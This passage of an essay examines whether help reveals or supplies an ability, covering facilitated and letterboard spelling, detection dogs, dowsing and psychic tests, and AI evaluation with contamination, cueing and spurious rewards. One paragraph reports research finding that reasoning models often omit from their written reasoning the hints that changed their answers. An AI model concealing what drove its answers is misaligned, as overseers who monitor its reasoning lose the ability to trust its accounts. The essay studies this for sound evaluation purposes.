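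Boynton also objects that the students could have copied the letters from memory without knowing what the words meant. That is a good reason not to treat the result as proof that they could hold conversations. But a student who spells a word that nobody else in the room knows has passed a blind test, even if she does not understand it. According to Boynton, Cardinal told her in 2025 that the study was not intended to prove authorship.

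The other two studies were much smaller. Sheehan and Matuozzi asked three people to tell their helpers things the helpers didn't know. They reported that all three succeeded, but inconsistently. Weiss, Wagner and Bauman described a 13-year-old autistic boy who heard short stories and then answered questions about them with a helper who hadn't heard them. They thought he gave clear evidence of writing his own answers in two of three trials.

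Questions about a story can give away part of it. A helper who hears "Why did the boy go back to the shop?" knows that the story has a boy and a shop, and can sensibly guess why he went back. If the person asking has read the story, the test is also only single-blind. Researchers could fix both problems without making the test less friendly. They could keep the classroom, the usual helper and the weeks of practice, choose the test words from a whole dictionary, and have someone who doesn't know the word record the answer.

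If these studies are right and some typists did pass, then hiding the answer from the helper doesn't always disable the typist, though Biklen and Cardinal's argument about the relationship between typist and helper might suggest that it does. Researchers can address the remaining explanations, such as nerves and lack of practice. The Finnish researchers had already dealt with most of the sources of nerves, but they gave the children less practice. Seven of the 11 had taken part in a pilot test, and none had six weeks of trials.

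### Dogs when the evaluator doesn't know either

Comparing single-blind with double-blind certification tests can show how much a team depends on an evaluator who knows the answer. Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Behaviorist Book Club, analysed annual certification trials of drug-detection teams from 2012 to 2017. In 667 first attempts by 133 teams, the pass rate for vehicle searches was 94% in single-blind trials and 72% in double-blind trials. For luggage searches, the rates were 100% and 88%.

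Behaviorist Book Club concludes that handlers had been reading the evaluators' cues. That may be true, but the study's abstract doesn't state that conclusion, and the drop could have other causes. A handler who believes there is one target can stop after finding it. In the double-blind trials, nobody present knew how many targets there were, so handlers had to keep deciding whether to search further. If any searches had nothing hidden, some handlers may also have made mistakes on them, as the new teams did in Kaste's report. Handlers may also have been more nervous because they weren't used to this kind of test.

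DeChant and colleagues came closer to isolating the evaluator's influence by comparing searches that DeChant watched with searches during which she faced the wall. Every search had one target, and she told handlers at once whether an alert was correct. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of search for either the 14 professional teams or the 39 amateur teams that compete in scent-detection sports.

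This comparison is weaker than it looks. Among 14 teams, a drop as large as the one in the vehicle searches would mean about three more failures, which a study this small could easily miss. DeChant was also a trained researcher who knew about unintentional cues. DeChant and colleagues warn that a less impartial judge, or one who badly wants the dog to succeed, might still give such cues. A certification evaluator may well have worked with the handlers for years, which could make the evaluator less impartial.

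The two results are therefore compatible. Perhaps evaluators in ordinary certifications give cues and DeChant didn't, or perhaps the certifications made handlers nervous, while little depended on the result of her experiment. Either way, her teams' results are some evidence that a dog can search just as well when nobody watching knows the answer. Handlers who blame a double-blind failure on the conditions would have to point to something more specific, such as the pressure of an examination.

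### Whether practice restored an ability or built one

Many of the teams that failed their first double-blind trial passed a second one. Quigley-McBride and colleagues think this suggests that some of the problems are easy to fix with practice. But some of these teams would have passed the second time without learning anything. Suppose every team has a 72% chance of passing any double-blind vehicle search. Then about 72% of the teams that fail the first search will pass the second. If some teams are consistently better than others, the ones that fail will tend to be weaker, and fewer of them will pass the second time. To show that practice helped, the second-attempt pass rate would have to be higher than similar teams would achieve without practice.

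If the improvement was real, it could have come from the dog or the handler. In DeChant's first experiment, handlers sometimes didn't call an alert when their dogs reached a target. Video of these misses showed that the amateurs' dogs had sniffed at the target about three seconds longer than at a similar spot nearby, and the professionals' dogs almost ten seconds longer. The dogs seem to have noticed something, but didn't give an alert that their handlers could recognise. With practice, a handler could learn to see the change in behaviour. Reading the dog without help from an evaluator would be a new skill for the handler, even though the dog's sense of smell would not have changed.

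Testing the simpler skill first can help to distinguish an existing ability from a newly learned one. In the experiment with taped parcels, every dog could already recognise C4, so Bunker and colleagues could reasonably suggest that training helped the dogs to use that ability on sealed boxes, though repeated practice might also explain the gain. Most of the dogs needed extra training to recognise TNT at all. These dogs failed at first because they hadn't yet learned to recognise it, and changing the atmosphere of the test would not have helped.

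A lack of experience also seems to explain some of the failures in *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025). The study tried out a demanding American standard at three sites, with the handlers that Sucher and colleagues later wrote about. To pass, a team had to find 90% of the explosives and give false alerts on fewer than 10% of the other items. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day passed. The best team found 88%, with a false-alert rate of 6%.

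These searches were all single-blind, so the evaluators knew the answers and could have helped the teams without meaning to. Double-blind conditions can't be why the teams failed. Karpinsky and colleagues point out that four of the six explosives are expensive or hard to obtain, and that some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year. Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, told FIU News (*New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*) that she didn't think the standards were too high and that handlers weren't getting the support they needed.

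Karpinsky and colleagues also suggest that teams may have been anxious or unfamiliar with the trial at first, because many did better on the second day. At the first site, the detection rate for one explosive in taped boxes rose from 5% to 67%. But only 12 teams searched those boxes on the second day, compared with 20 on the first, so part of the change may reflect which teams took part. The results at the third site are odd if teams were simply settling in, because detection rates there stayed the same or fell, and the rate for one explosive dropped from 92% to 35%.

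Handlers may not be good judges of whether their dogs have improved. Sucher and colleagues interviewed them only at the second and third sites, where many said their dogs had improved on the second day. The scores from the third site don't support that claim.

The trials also included more realistic searches, such as those of people with baggage, piles of luggage and a large outdoor area. If the formal searches had suppressed the dogs' ability, the dogs should have done much better in the realistic ones, but on the whole they didn't. The eight teams that found more than 70% of the explosives in the formal searches averaged 79% in those and 86% in the realistic ones. Most teams that did badly in the formal searches also did badly in the realistic ones. Two exceptions found no more than half the explosives in the formal searches but 100% and 80% in the realistic ones, so their handlers would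 have some reason to complain about the formal test.

This evidence is limited because the realistic searches took place on the same days, with evaluators present. A nervous handler might have done badly in both kinds of search. Comparing the scores with those from unannounced blind checks during the team's normal work would show whether nerves matter.

For mantrailing dogs, an easier task didn't help much. Volmary tested volunteer handlers and their dogs with only one trail to follow, under routine training conditions, before testing whether dogs could choose between four people's trails. With one trail, the dogs set off in the right direction in 28% of 72 trials and found the person in 15%.

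### Psychic claims in tests that believers helped to design

Psychical researchers often blame failures on a sceptical experimenter. Richard Wiseman, a sceptic, and Marilyn Schlitz, a believer, tested this explanation in experiments on staring by running the same blind procedure with the same equipment. In the first study, published in 1997, each tested 16 people at Wiseman's laboratory in England. The experimenter either stared at the participant's image on a monitor or looked away, for half-minute periods in a random order.

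Schlitz's participants showed different skin activity when she was staring, by an amount that luck would produce about one time in 25, while Wiseman's showed no such difference. The second study, at Schlitz's institute in California, gave a similar split. These results give the suppression objection some support, since an apparent ability showed up with the friendly experimenter while the test stayed blind. But each experimenter ran their own sessions, so the difference could also have come from how carefully they followed the procedure, or from luck.

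The last study, published in 2006 with two further researchers, Caroline Watt and Dean Radin, was meant to find out what Schlitz was doing differently. Participants should have reacted whenever she greeted them, whoever did the staring, if her warmth mattered, or whenever she stared at them if her staring mattered. Neither happened, and because the original effect had disappeared, the study couldn't explain it. The simplest explanation is that the first two results came from luck or some small error, though the study could have missed a weak effect.

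Zoltan Kekecs and colleagues (2023) went further in the Transparent Psi Project by having believers and sceptics agree on the whole protocol beforehand. They repeated an experiment the psychologist Daryl Bem published in 2011. Students saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid an erotic picture. The computer chose the picture's position at random only after they had guessed, so a score above 50% would suggest they could sense the future. Bem's 100 students got 53.1% right.

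A panel of 29 researchers, including supporters and opponents of Bem's claim, worked out the new protocol and what would count as success or failure. The project published its data as they came in, and outside auditors monitored the work. Ten laboratories tested more than 2,000 people, who made 37,836 guesses at the erotic pictures. They got 49.89% right, about 40 fewer hits than the 18,918 expected by chance. With so many guesses, luck would seldom shift the score by more than half a percentage point. If Bem's rate had been correct, they should have got more than 1,100 hits above chance.

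Unsuitable conditions are unlikely to explain this failure, because people who expected the effect had helped to choose them. The experiment was also undemanding, since participants only sat at a computer and guessed, and had no claimed ability to defend. They were ordinary volunteers, as were the people Bem's claim was about, so the result counts against his claim but doesn't show that no gifted psychic exists.

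Sympathetic testers can also see an ability that isn't there. In the late 1980s the German government paid for a large study of dowsers, who say they can find underground water with a rod or forked stick. The physicists Hans-Dieter Betz and Herbert König ran it near Munich. They tried out about 500 dowsers and chose 43 promising ones for the main trials in a barn. On the ground floor, they moved a pipe carrying water to random positions along a ten-metre line. A dowser on the floor above, who couldn't see the pipe, tried to locate it.

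After 843 trials, the physicists accepted that most of the dowsers had done poorly. But they argued that a few had done so well that chance could hardly explain it, and concluded that dowsing was real. Jim Enright, a physiologist at the University of California, San Diego, reanalysed their data in 1995 and thought the successes were luck. With 43 dowsers, a few are bound to do well in some series of trials, and the ones the physicists singled out didn't reliably repeat their success in other series.

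Enright compared the dowsers with someone who always points to the middle of the line. If the pipe's positions were evenly spread, that person would miss it by about two and a half metres on average. Of the six best dowsers, the top one was closer to the pipe than that person by an average of four millimetres, and the other five were further away. Enright also objected that the physicists had used an unusual statistical method. They should have chosen the method before the trials, because researchers who try several methods afterwards are likely to find one that gives an impressive result.

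The Munich dowsers had sympathetic testers, a familiar kind of task and hundreds of trials, so a hostile atmosphere can't explain why most of them failed. The results of those who seemed to succeed show why an agreed protocol should cover the analysis as well as the room and the apparatus.

### Checking the ability in the open first

Some testers ask claimants to try the apparatus before the blind trials, while they know the answer. The magician James Randi, who for decades offered a prize to anyone who could demonstrate a paranormal ability, often worked this way. With a dowser, for example, the tester runs water through one of the pipes and tells the dowser which one. The dowser walks over it, and the rod dips. The tester then asks whether anything is interfering, such as a natural stream below the pipe, electric cables or the people watching. If the dowser says yes, the tester moves or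 changes the set-up. If not, the tester hides the choice of pipe and the blind trials begin.

The open trial shows that the dowser's usual response still happens in these conditions. It doesn't show that the dowser can find water, since someone who knows where the pipe is may tilt the rod without noticing. If the response stops matching the water once the dowser doesn't know where it is, the cables and the audience are poor explanations for the failure. The dowser could still say that uncertainty spoils the response, but people hire dowsers because they don't know where the water is.

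In 1990 a German sceptics' organisation tested about 30 dowsers in Kassel, using plastic pipes buried half a metre under a field. Coloured strips on the ground marked the pipes, so the dowsers only had to say whether water was flowing. Before the test, all of them signed a statement that it was fair and that they expected to be right every time. As a group, they did no better than chance.

A dowser may say that the gift faded during the afternoon, as psychical researchers say of many high scorers. Testers can therefore repeat the open trial, in which the dowser knows which pipe is running, after the blind ones. If the rod no longer dips over that pipe, the tester has a reason to stop and try another day. If it dips as strongly as it did in the morning, the dowser's response hasn't faded, and tiredness doesn't explain the misses in between.

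## Whether help reveals an ability or supplies it

Typists' helpers and AI evaluators both say their support reveals an existing ability. Help can supply an answer only if it varies with the answer. Reading glasses help someone read an eye chart without supplying the letters, because the lenses are the same whichever letters are on the chart. A friend who whispers the letters can supply them, because the whispers change with the chart.

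A quiet room, a rest break, and a program that lets a model run its own code are the same for every question. But someone holding a letter board in the air can move it differently for each letter, and a tester can write a different hint for each question. That doesn't prove that the help supplied anything, but it is a reason to work out how much it could have.

### How much a cue has to carry

The information a helper conveys can be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of 26 equally likely letters takes log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits, so a helper who had to convey every letter from scratch would need the equivalent of almost five yes/no signals per letter.

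English is much more predictable than that. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, measured this in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by asking people to guess a text one character at a time. In one passage of 102 characters, including spaces, the reader got 79 right on the first guess. Shannon estimated that each character of ordinary English carries only 0.6 to 1.3 bits for a reader who knows the hundred characters before it.

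In Jaswal's eye-tracking study, one speller's answer to a question about waiting included the words "I feel like world is waiting on me not the other way around". Those 47 letters carry about 221 bits if each is a free choice from the alphabet, or about 47 bits at roughly one bit per letter.

The information in a message is also spread unevenly across its letters. After "sunfl", hardly anyone needs help with "ower", but the first letter of a word is often hard to predict. A helper who influenced only the beginnings of some words could decide much of a message, with habit completing the rest.

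A single movement can carry several bits of information if its timing matters. Clever Hans stopped tapping when his questioner's head jerked, so the timing of that movement determined which number he gave. Picking one number out of 20 takes 4.3 bits, nearly as much as picking any letter of the alphabet.

This saving requires a speller who can already predict how common words continue, though, because someone with no knowledge of English spelling would need the full 4.7 bits for every letter. Critics who think a few cues are enough are therefore assuming that the speller knows some letter patterns, though not necessarily what the words mean.

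Jaswal has found evidence of such knowledge. In a later study, nonspeaking autistic people tapped letters as they lit up on a tablet, and were quicker when the letters came in a familiar English order. According to The Transmitter's *Some minimally verbal autistic people show signs of written language familiarity*, the critics Katharine Beals and Ralf Schlosser regard this as another indirect attempt to prove authorship. The study can't prove authorship, since the tablet showed people which letter to tap, but it does suggest that some of them know more about written English than their teachers may have assumed. That knowledge would also make them easier to cue.

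### Nine spellers and an eye-tracker

The main argument that letterboard helpers could not be supplying the answers is that the spelling is too fast. The Jaswal Lab recruited participants from a centre that teaches the method, where staff chose ten skilled users. One produced no usable data. The other nine were 20 years old on average and had been learning the letterboard for at least two and a quarter years.

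The same assistant worked with all the participants. She read aloud a short lesson, either on the corpse flower or on how Polynesians discovered Hawaii, and asked 24 questions. Some required spelling a word, others required a fact from the lesson, and the rest had several possible answers or no fixed answer. The lesson and questions were new to the participants. The assistant held the board upright in front of each participant and did not touch them.

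| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters that fitted the word being spelled | 94% on average |
| Time between leaving one letter and touching the next, within correctly spelled words | 0.95 seconds (median) |
| Each speller's longest run of correct letters | 22 to 47 letters |
| Correct letters the speller looked at before touching | 71% on average, from 32% to 99% |
| How long before the touch that look began | 0.48 seconds (median) |

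To cue each letter, the assistant would have had to give a signal, and the speller would have had to notice it, work out which of 26 letters it meant and point. Jaswal and his two co-authors expected this to be slow and full of mistakes. They found that the spellers paused before starting a new word and were quicker with common pairs of letters, such as "nt", than with rare ones, such as "tn". Fluent typists show similar patterns. Six of the nine spellers never looked at the assistant while spelling.

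The argument from speed depends heavily on the assumption that a speller chooses among 26 letters each time. In 1953 Ray Hyman found that people's reaction times depend on how unexpected a signal is as well as on how many signals are possible. A speller who has just pointed to "sunfl" is not really choosing among 26 letters, because the next one is easy to predict. Pauses before new words and faster pointing to common letter pairs resemble fluent typing, but they don't show whether the speller is relying on cues. A writer pauses before a new word to plan it, but a speller who relies on cues would also pause there, because that is where she needs the most information. Common pairs would be quicker in both cases.

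The high accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers counted a letter as correct if it fitted the word that emerged, whether or not that word answered the question. A helper who can spell would also produce well-spelled words.

*In which Vikram Jaswal fails to establish the authenticity of S2C* replies that a speller could follow some cues without having to interpret them. The assistant might shift the board so that a letter moves towards the speller's outstretched finger, or her free hand might make the required movement just before the speller does. The paper compares such cues to the pressure used to turn a horse, and adds that one letter a second is slow even for someone typing with one finger.

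The researchers had anticipated the objection about the moving board. They argued that people who merely held out a finger would have no reason to look at each letter beforehand, but these spellers usually did. This is good evidence against the crudest kind of cueing, at least for the speller who looked ahead at 99% of the letters. It is weaker for the speller who looked ahead at 32%, though the eye-tracker worked better for some people than for others.

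The critic answers that a cue could guide the eyes as well as the finger. Jaswal's team thought spellers following such faint signals would look at several wrong letters first, whereas the right letter was usually the first or second they looked at. But their argument again assumes each cue has to single out one letter from the whole alphabet.

The study did not measure how fast cued spelling is. Researchers could find out by training volunteers for some months to follow an assistant's small movements, then recording them with the same eye-tracker. If the volunteers stayed slow and error-prone, Jaswal's argument would be much stronger.

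The assistant also knew the answer in every condition, since she had read the lesson aloud herself. Jaswal's team points out that letterboard teaching uses material the assistant knows, which may explain why some spellers find it hard to convey information the assistant doesn't have. But a colleague could read the lesson aloud while the assistant waited outside. The speller would then face the same familiar task when the assistant returned and asked about the corpse flower.

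Jaswal accepts that an assistant can influence a speller. Jaswal Lab's *Video Abstract, Summary and FAQs* compares appropriate influence to helping someone find a word or finishing their sentence. But someone who can talk will object if a friend finishes the sentence wrongly, whereas a speller usually has to object through the same board, held by the same person.

The lab also calls the results an "existence proof" that some people can convey their own thoughts this way. Such a proof would require ruling out cueing for at least one of the nine. The eye movements make some simple kinds of cueing unlikely, but they don't rule out a cue that the speller's eyes could follow.

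### Wrong in the headset, right on the board

Jaswal has since worked with engineers at the University of Calgary on headsets that show letters or answers in the air in front of the wearer, so that nobody has to hold a board. In a pilot study published in 2023, Shahidi, Alabood and colleagues gave one 19-year-old letterboard user a lesson on the history of the bicycle, followed by 13 questions with two to four options each. Beals quotes the results in a blog post, *Can HoloLens lessons liberate S2Ced individuals from their facilitators?* (2026). The user made 38 attempts and got nine questions right. Four times, the researchers asked him to answer on the ordinary letterboard straight after a wrong choice, and he was right each time.

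Shahidi and colleagues concluded that the participant was uncomfortable with parts of their design. He spelled on the letterboard that the headset's narrow view made it hard to handle more than three options. Beals thinks the researchers had accidentally run something like a message-passing test, in which the answers were right when the helper held a board and wrong otherwise.

The headset score gives little support to either view. He was right in 24% of his attempts, and guessing would average 25% if every question had four options, or more if some had fewer. He might not have known the answers, or he might have known them and been unable to press the right button. The four correct answers on the board are more striking, but before each one he had just learned that one option was wrong. If these questions had three options each, he would have had one chance in 16 of guessing all four. His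 complaint about the headset doesn't settle the question because it also came through the held board.

The switch to the board changed both the equipment and what the helper could do. To separate the two effects, the researchers could have kept the board and used a helper who hadn't heard the questions. They could also have told the person being tested the right answer while he was wearing the headset. If he still pressed the wrong button, the headset would be the likely problem.

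A follow-up used simpler questions with two or three options. The participants got 24 of 36 right at the first attempt, and guessing would give about 16, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the score. But their communication partner was allowed to give encouragement such as "you almost got it", which can hint at the answer when there are only two or three buttons. After a second attempt they had 31 right, while someone who guessed and never repeated a wrong choice would average 32.

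The researchers traced half of the 12 first-attempt errors to hands that moved too fast for the device. In *HoloType* (2024), a master's thesis on the project, Shahidi concluded that the participants' performance was consistent with their work with a human educator. That is encouraging for the headset, but it doesn't show who produces the answers when the educator is present.

Another headset study gives some support to the view that the equipment causes errors. Participants chose letters by looking at them, first with the correct letter flashing and then without. Beals reports in *Can the HoloGaze liberate S2Ced individuals from their facilitators?* (2025) that they chose wrongly 42% of the time with flashing and 39% without. Picking a flashing letter doesn't require knowing how to spell, so many of the errors must have come from the device or from not understanding what to do with it. A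 poor score in such a headset is therefore weak evidence of whether someone can spell.

*Actually there are published authorship results for S2C/RPM… and they aren’t good* quotes a judge's 2022 memorandum from a school lawsuit in Pennsylvania. Three teachers visited a student's spelling clinic, and one brought questions from a history exam. The student seemed anxious and his answers were wrong. His communication partner then asked for the answer key, and the answers started coming out right, although the equipment stayed the same.

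The key may have supplied the answers, or it may have calmed the partner and so calmed the student. The same critical essay quotes an account, attributed to another speller, that gives the second explanation. It describes an aide whose fear of maths made it hard for the speller to concentrate in algebra, until the school replaced her with an aide who loved maths. In both stories, the helper gained confidence and knowledge together. A tester could separate their effects by giving a confident helper a key with some wrong answers, as in the tests with mismatched pictures.

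### The missing letterboard tests

These stories matter more than they should because so few proper tests exist. Schlosser, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, looked for studies whose design could show who wrote the messages. The Transmitter reports that they found 5,856 published studies mentioning these methods, none of which adequately tested authorship by their criteria. An earlier review found 108 studies that mentioned the Rapid Prompting Method, none of which had tested it.

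The review found no eligible studies, so it leaves open whether letterboard users would pass or fail a blind test. It also means that nobody can cite a published blind test that they passed. The reviewers call for controlled trials.

Jaswal told The Transmitter that the reviewers' criteria were too narrow and biased. He objected that they excluded methods standard in other fields, such as eye-tracking and the analysis of movement and writing style. Some of the reviewers, including Beals, are prominent critics of assisted typing, so close scrutiny of their criteria is reasonable. But in this objection he lists other kinds of evidence and doesn't name a blind test that the reviewers overlooked. Those other methods could help answer the question if researchers first showed that the methods can distinguish cued from uncued spelling.

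A blind test of one mother and her son was nearly published in 2018. The researchers ran both blinded and unblinded trials and found no evidence of authentic communication. The mother withdrew her consent, saying that her identity had been compromised, and the journal did not publish the study. According to *ASHA 2025*, researchers who dispute the review told the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association that they were running "rigorous trials examining authorship" and hoped to present them at its 2026 convention.

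### What independent typing would show

If a person types with nobody nearby, no helper can be supplying the words. Testers then only need to ask something unexpected, so that the person can't type a passage learned by heart, and they don't need to hide anything from anyone. One clear case would refute the claim that nobody who learned through these methods can write. But as Stock argues, it would leave open who wrote that person's earlier, assisted messages.

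It also would not show how often the methods succeed. Mukhopadhyay's figure in the Oman Observer is about 15 independent writers or typists among thousands of students. That is less than 1% even if "thousands" means only 2,000, though some of the other students may still be learning.

Jaswal said on a podcast, quoted by the critic of the eye-tracking study, that independent typists still benefit from having someone there to redirect them when their attention wanders. A partner could do that while facing away from the keyboard, where they couldn't see which letter the finger was approaching and so couldn't time a signal to it. Observers would hear any answer the partner spoke aloud.

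According to the Jaswal Lab, all nine participants in the 2020 study were working towards communicating without anyone holding the board. A follow-up could report how many now do, and whether they can answer similar open questions as fluently as they did in the study.

### How testers can supply a model's answers

A tester can cue an AI model without meaning to. Suppose someone who knows the answers asks "Are you sure?" only when the model gets one wrong. On a question with two options, that gives the answer away. The model may switch to the right option, and the tester may believe that encouragement brought out its knowledge. Asking "Are you sure?" after every answer would remove the cue.

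A model's own account may not reveal that it used a hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to prompts and examined cases where the model changed its answer to match. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Wegner's experiments showed that people, too, can misjudge who is responsible for an answer. A tester therefore has to compare answers with and without the hint.

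Help can also come after the model has finished. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20, but the system's success rate is 64% only if someone can recognise a correct attempt. A person who picks at random is still right 5% of the time. Picking one attempt out of 20 can add up to 4.3 bits of information, so a picker who already knows the answer may supply most of what makes the final choice correct.

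Sometimes the picker doesn't need to know the answer. For example, a computer can check whether a formal proof is valid without having been given a proof to compare it with. Anyone who uses the model for proofs can use the checker too, so it is fair to count it as part of the system. Counting a human expert's choice is misleading if the model's users won't have an expert.

Training, too, can either bring out a skill or teach it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found what looked like a clear case of bringing one out. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on maths problems with a method that makes answers like the rewarded ones more likely. Its score on MATH-500, a standard test, rose by about 29 percentage points when they rewarded correct answers, and still rose by about 21 when they gave out rewards at random.

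Random rewards, like the reading glasses, don't depend on which answers are right. The improvement therefore had to come from something already in the model, though not necessarily skill at mathematics.

### Questions the model has not seen

Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which includes many test questions with their answers. A model may then reproduce an answer from its training text, a problem researchers call contamination. This help came before the test began, so someone who watches only the test won't see it.

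In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Mingqi Wu and colleagues tested the same Qwen model for contamination. They gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had it continue. It reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from another developer. On questions from a newer test, Qwen's rate fell to zero. It had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 questions in training.

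The researchers then had a computer generate new arithmetic problems, which could not have been in the training text. Rewards for correct answers consistently improved the model's performance on these problems, but random rewards did not. The random rewards in the earlier experiment had probably helped bring out remembered material. So help can reveal something already there without revealing the ability the test was meant to measure.

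Fresh or private questions work as a blind test because the model could not have learned the answers from its training text. Testers can write questions after training has ended, or keep a set unpublished. They can also alter old questions so that a remembered answer is wrong.

For *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues altered 279 difficult problems from a published collection. They kept the wording similar but changed each problem so that the original method no longer worked. The score of OpenAI's o1-mini fell by about 16 percentage points. Some of that drop may have occurred because the new problems were harder, so a fair comparison needs altered problems that people find about as difficult as the originals.

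Models can also pass such tests. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, keep its six problems secret until the exam. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, scoring 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The models had trained on many older problems, as human contestants do, but could not have memorised solutions to the new ones.

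### Running the test again without the helper

The main difference between testing a person and testing a model is how easily the tester can remove the help. A person remembers the first attempt and may be upset by the change, but a tester can delete one sentence from a model's prompt and rerun the test. If the score drops, the sentence was helping, and the tester can read it to see whether it explained the task or gave away part of the answer.

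A tester who runs the model can record every input it receives during the test, but a letterboard session has no such record. Even a good video may miss a slight shift of the board or a change in the helper's breathing, and observers may disagree about which movements mattered.

The training text is harder to inspect. Companies seldom publish it, so outsiders usually can't search it for the test questions and have to rely on new ones. But if a model runs only on a company's own computers, testers have to send the company those questions, and unless it agrees not to keep them, they could end up in the next model's training text.

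## Which mistake costs more

People often have to act before they know whether an ability is real. A teacher has to choose lessons for a pupil who may or may not understand them, and a guard has to decide whether to open a suitcase. They might deny an ability that exists or credit one that doesn't. Defenders of disputed abilities usually worry more about the first mistake, and critics about the second, so they could agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what to do.

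### A rule for acting in doubt

Let *p* be the probability that the ability is real, *D* the cost of denying a real ability, and *F* the cost of crediting one that doesn't exist. Acting as if the ability is real has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and acting as if it is absent has an expected cost of *p* × *D*. Acting as if the ability is real is therefore better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *D*).

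Suppose a nonspeaking teenager types messages with a helper, asking for ordinary history lessons, and there is a 20% chance that he is the author. If the helper is the author and his teacher gives him the lessons, the teenager may sit through material he can't follow. If he is the author and she keeps him on picture cards, he loses years of education. If she considers that loss 19 times as bad, she should teach him history when the chance that he is the author is above 5%, as it is here.

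A few years later, he types "yes" with a helper when a surgeon asks him to consent to an operation that will leave him infertile. If the helper wrote the answer, operating would sterilise a man who never agreed. If he wrote it himself, waiting for someone to check delays the operation by a few months. If the unwanted operation is 49 times as bad as the delay, the surgeon would need to be at least 98% sure that the man wrote the answer before operating, and should wait.

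The probability is 20% in both cases. These costs are invented, and real ones are hard to measure, but the example shows why it is possible to take what a person types into account without believing all of it.

### The least dangerous assumption

Advocates of assisted typing often appeal to a principle that special-education researcher Anne Donnellan proposed in 1984. She argued that without conclusive evidence, educators should make the assumption that would do the least damage to a student's chances of an independent adult life if wrong. Jorgensen (2022), in *Least Dangerous Assumption*, uses this principle to argue for high expectations of students labelled intellectually disabled.

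Donnellan's principle compares how bad the mistakes are, but not how likely they are. This is reasonable when the probabilities are largely unknown, but less so as evidence builds up. The principle also leads to different conclusions for different decisions. Assuming that a pupil understands history is probably less dangerous than assuming he doesn't, but assuming that he writes his assisted messages could be more dangerous, because his teachers might stop teaching him to ask for food or the toilet in ways he could manage alone.

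Prizant and Jessica Teixeira argue that ethical practice "requires balancing these risks, rather than allowing one to dominate the conversation". *Autism Spectrum News Issue platforms FC* quotes this passage and objects that Prizant and Teixeira emphasize the risk of missing a real ability much more than the risk of helpers controlling the messages. In his own article in Autism Spectrum News' *Giving Voice to Nonspeakers* (2026), Prizant accepts that any influence by helpers is a concern, but warns that rejecting the methods altogether could silence people who have something to say.

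Dawnmarie Gaivin, who trains letterboard partners and is the mother of a speller, describes the other risk more bluntly in the same issue. She writes that when a partner's influence enters open communication, "it doesn't color the message - it replaces it." She concludes that partners need better training. But a partner who doesn't notice the influence can't correct it, so training also needs a way to detect it, such as a blind test.

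### Whether it is ethical to test

Jared Hansen, the parent of a speller, argues against such tests in "Why Message-Passing Tests Are Unethical," published in Autism Spectrum News. He appeals to three principles from the Belmont Report, which underlies American rules on research with people. Under these principles, researchers should respect people's autonomy and protect those who have less of it, do as much good and as little harm as possible, and distribute risks fairly.

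Hansen imagines a speller who has spent years shut out of conversations and has just begun to show what he thinks. An expert proposes testing him without his usual support. The speller knows that if he fails, his family may stop believing in him for good, and the fear paralyses him. Refusing to answer also counts as failing. Hansen would accept a test only if spellers willingly agreed to it, helped to design it and faced as little harm as possible.

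Hansen is right that this is too much to stake on one test, but testers can lower the stakes. A school could promise that lessons will continue whatever the result and that one failure won't settle the matter. It could limit the consequences to decisions that depend on who wrote the messages.

High stakes also make finding out the truth more valuable. Suppose each mistake does 100 units of harm and there is a 50% chance that a speller writes her own messages. Without a test, the expected harm is 50 whichever way the school acts. If genuine spellers pass 90% of the time and others pass 5% of the time by luck, acting on the result reduces the expected harm to 7.5. If genuine spellers pass only 30% of the time, it falls to 37.5. If they pass only 5% of the time, it stays at 50, and the test would upset people without reducing the expected harm.

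The ethical objection therefore depends partly on the factual claim that stress invalidates the tests. If that claim is false, refusing to test means that some people will continue to have someone else's words attributed to them. The critic of the 2026 issue makes this point in reply to Hansen, and argues that a test protects a person's right to communicate by showing whether someone else has taken over their communication.

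Consent is a harder problem, because a speller normally gives it through the helper. As at O. D. Heck, a guardian could agree on the speller's behalf, and the tester could stop if the speller seemed distressed.

### Accusations and consent

The critics' strongest examples are cases where other people acted on typed words. Education Week (1993) reported that the autistic teenage daughter of Mark Storch, a teacher in New York State, had typed, with an aide supporting her hand, that he had raped her more than 200 times. A family court eventually dismissed the charges, and Storch planned to sue the county and the facilitator.

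A similar case arose in Michigan years after researchers had published the main blind tests of FC. Police arrested Julian and Thal Wendrow in December 2007 over a rape accusation that their autistic daughter had typed with a school aide's help. The case was later dismissed. The DD News Blog, quoting the Detroit Free Press, reports that the school district settled the parents' lawsuit for $1.1 million in 2014, three weeks before trial.

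Ignoring an accusation the child really wrote may let the abuse continue, and believing one the helper wrote may send an innocent parent to jail. Even a small chance that the accusation is true justifies looking for other evidence and asking the child again with a helper who hasn't heard about it, but jailing someone requires a much higher probability.

Relying on FC for consent to sex also requires a high probability that the typed words are the disabled person's own, as the prosecution of Anna Stubblefield shows. Stubblefield, a philosopher at Rutgers University, published a defence of FC in 2011 that argued that opposition to the method can function as hate speech. In 2015 a New Jersey jury convicted her of sexually assaulting a man with cerebral palsy who did not speak. She said that they were in love and that he had consented by typing with her support. Prosecutors said he was intellectually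 disabled and unable to consent.

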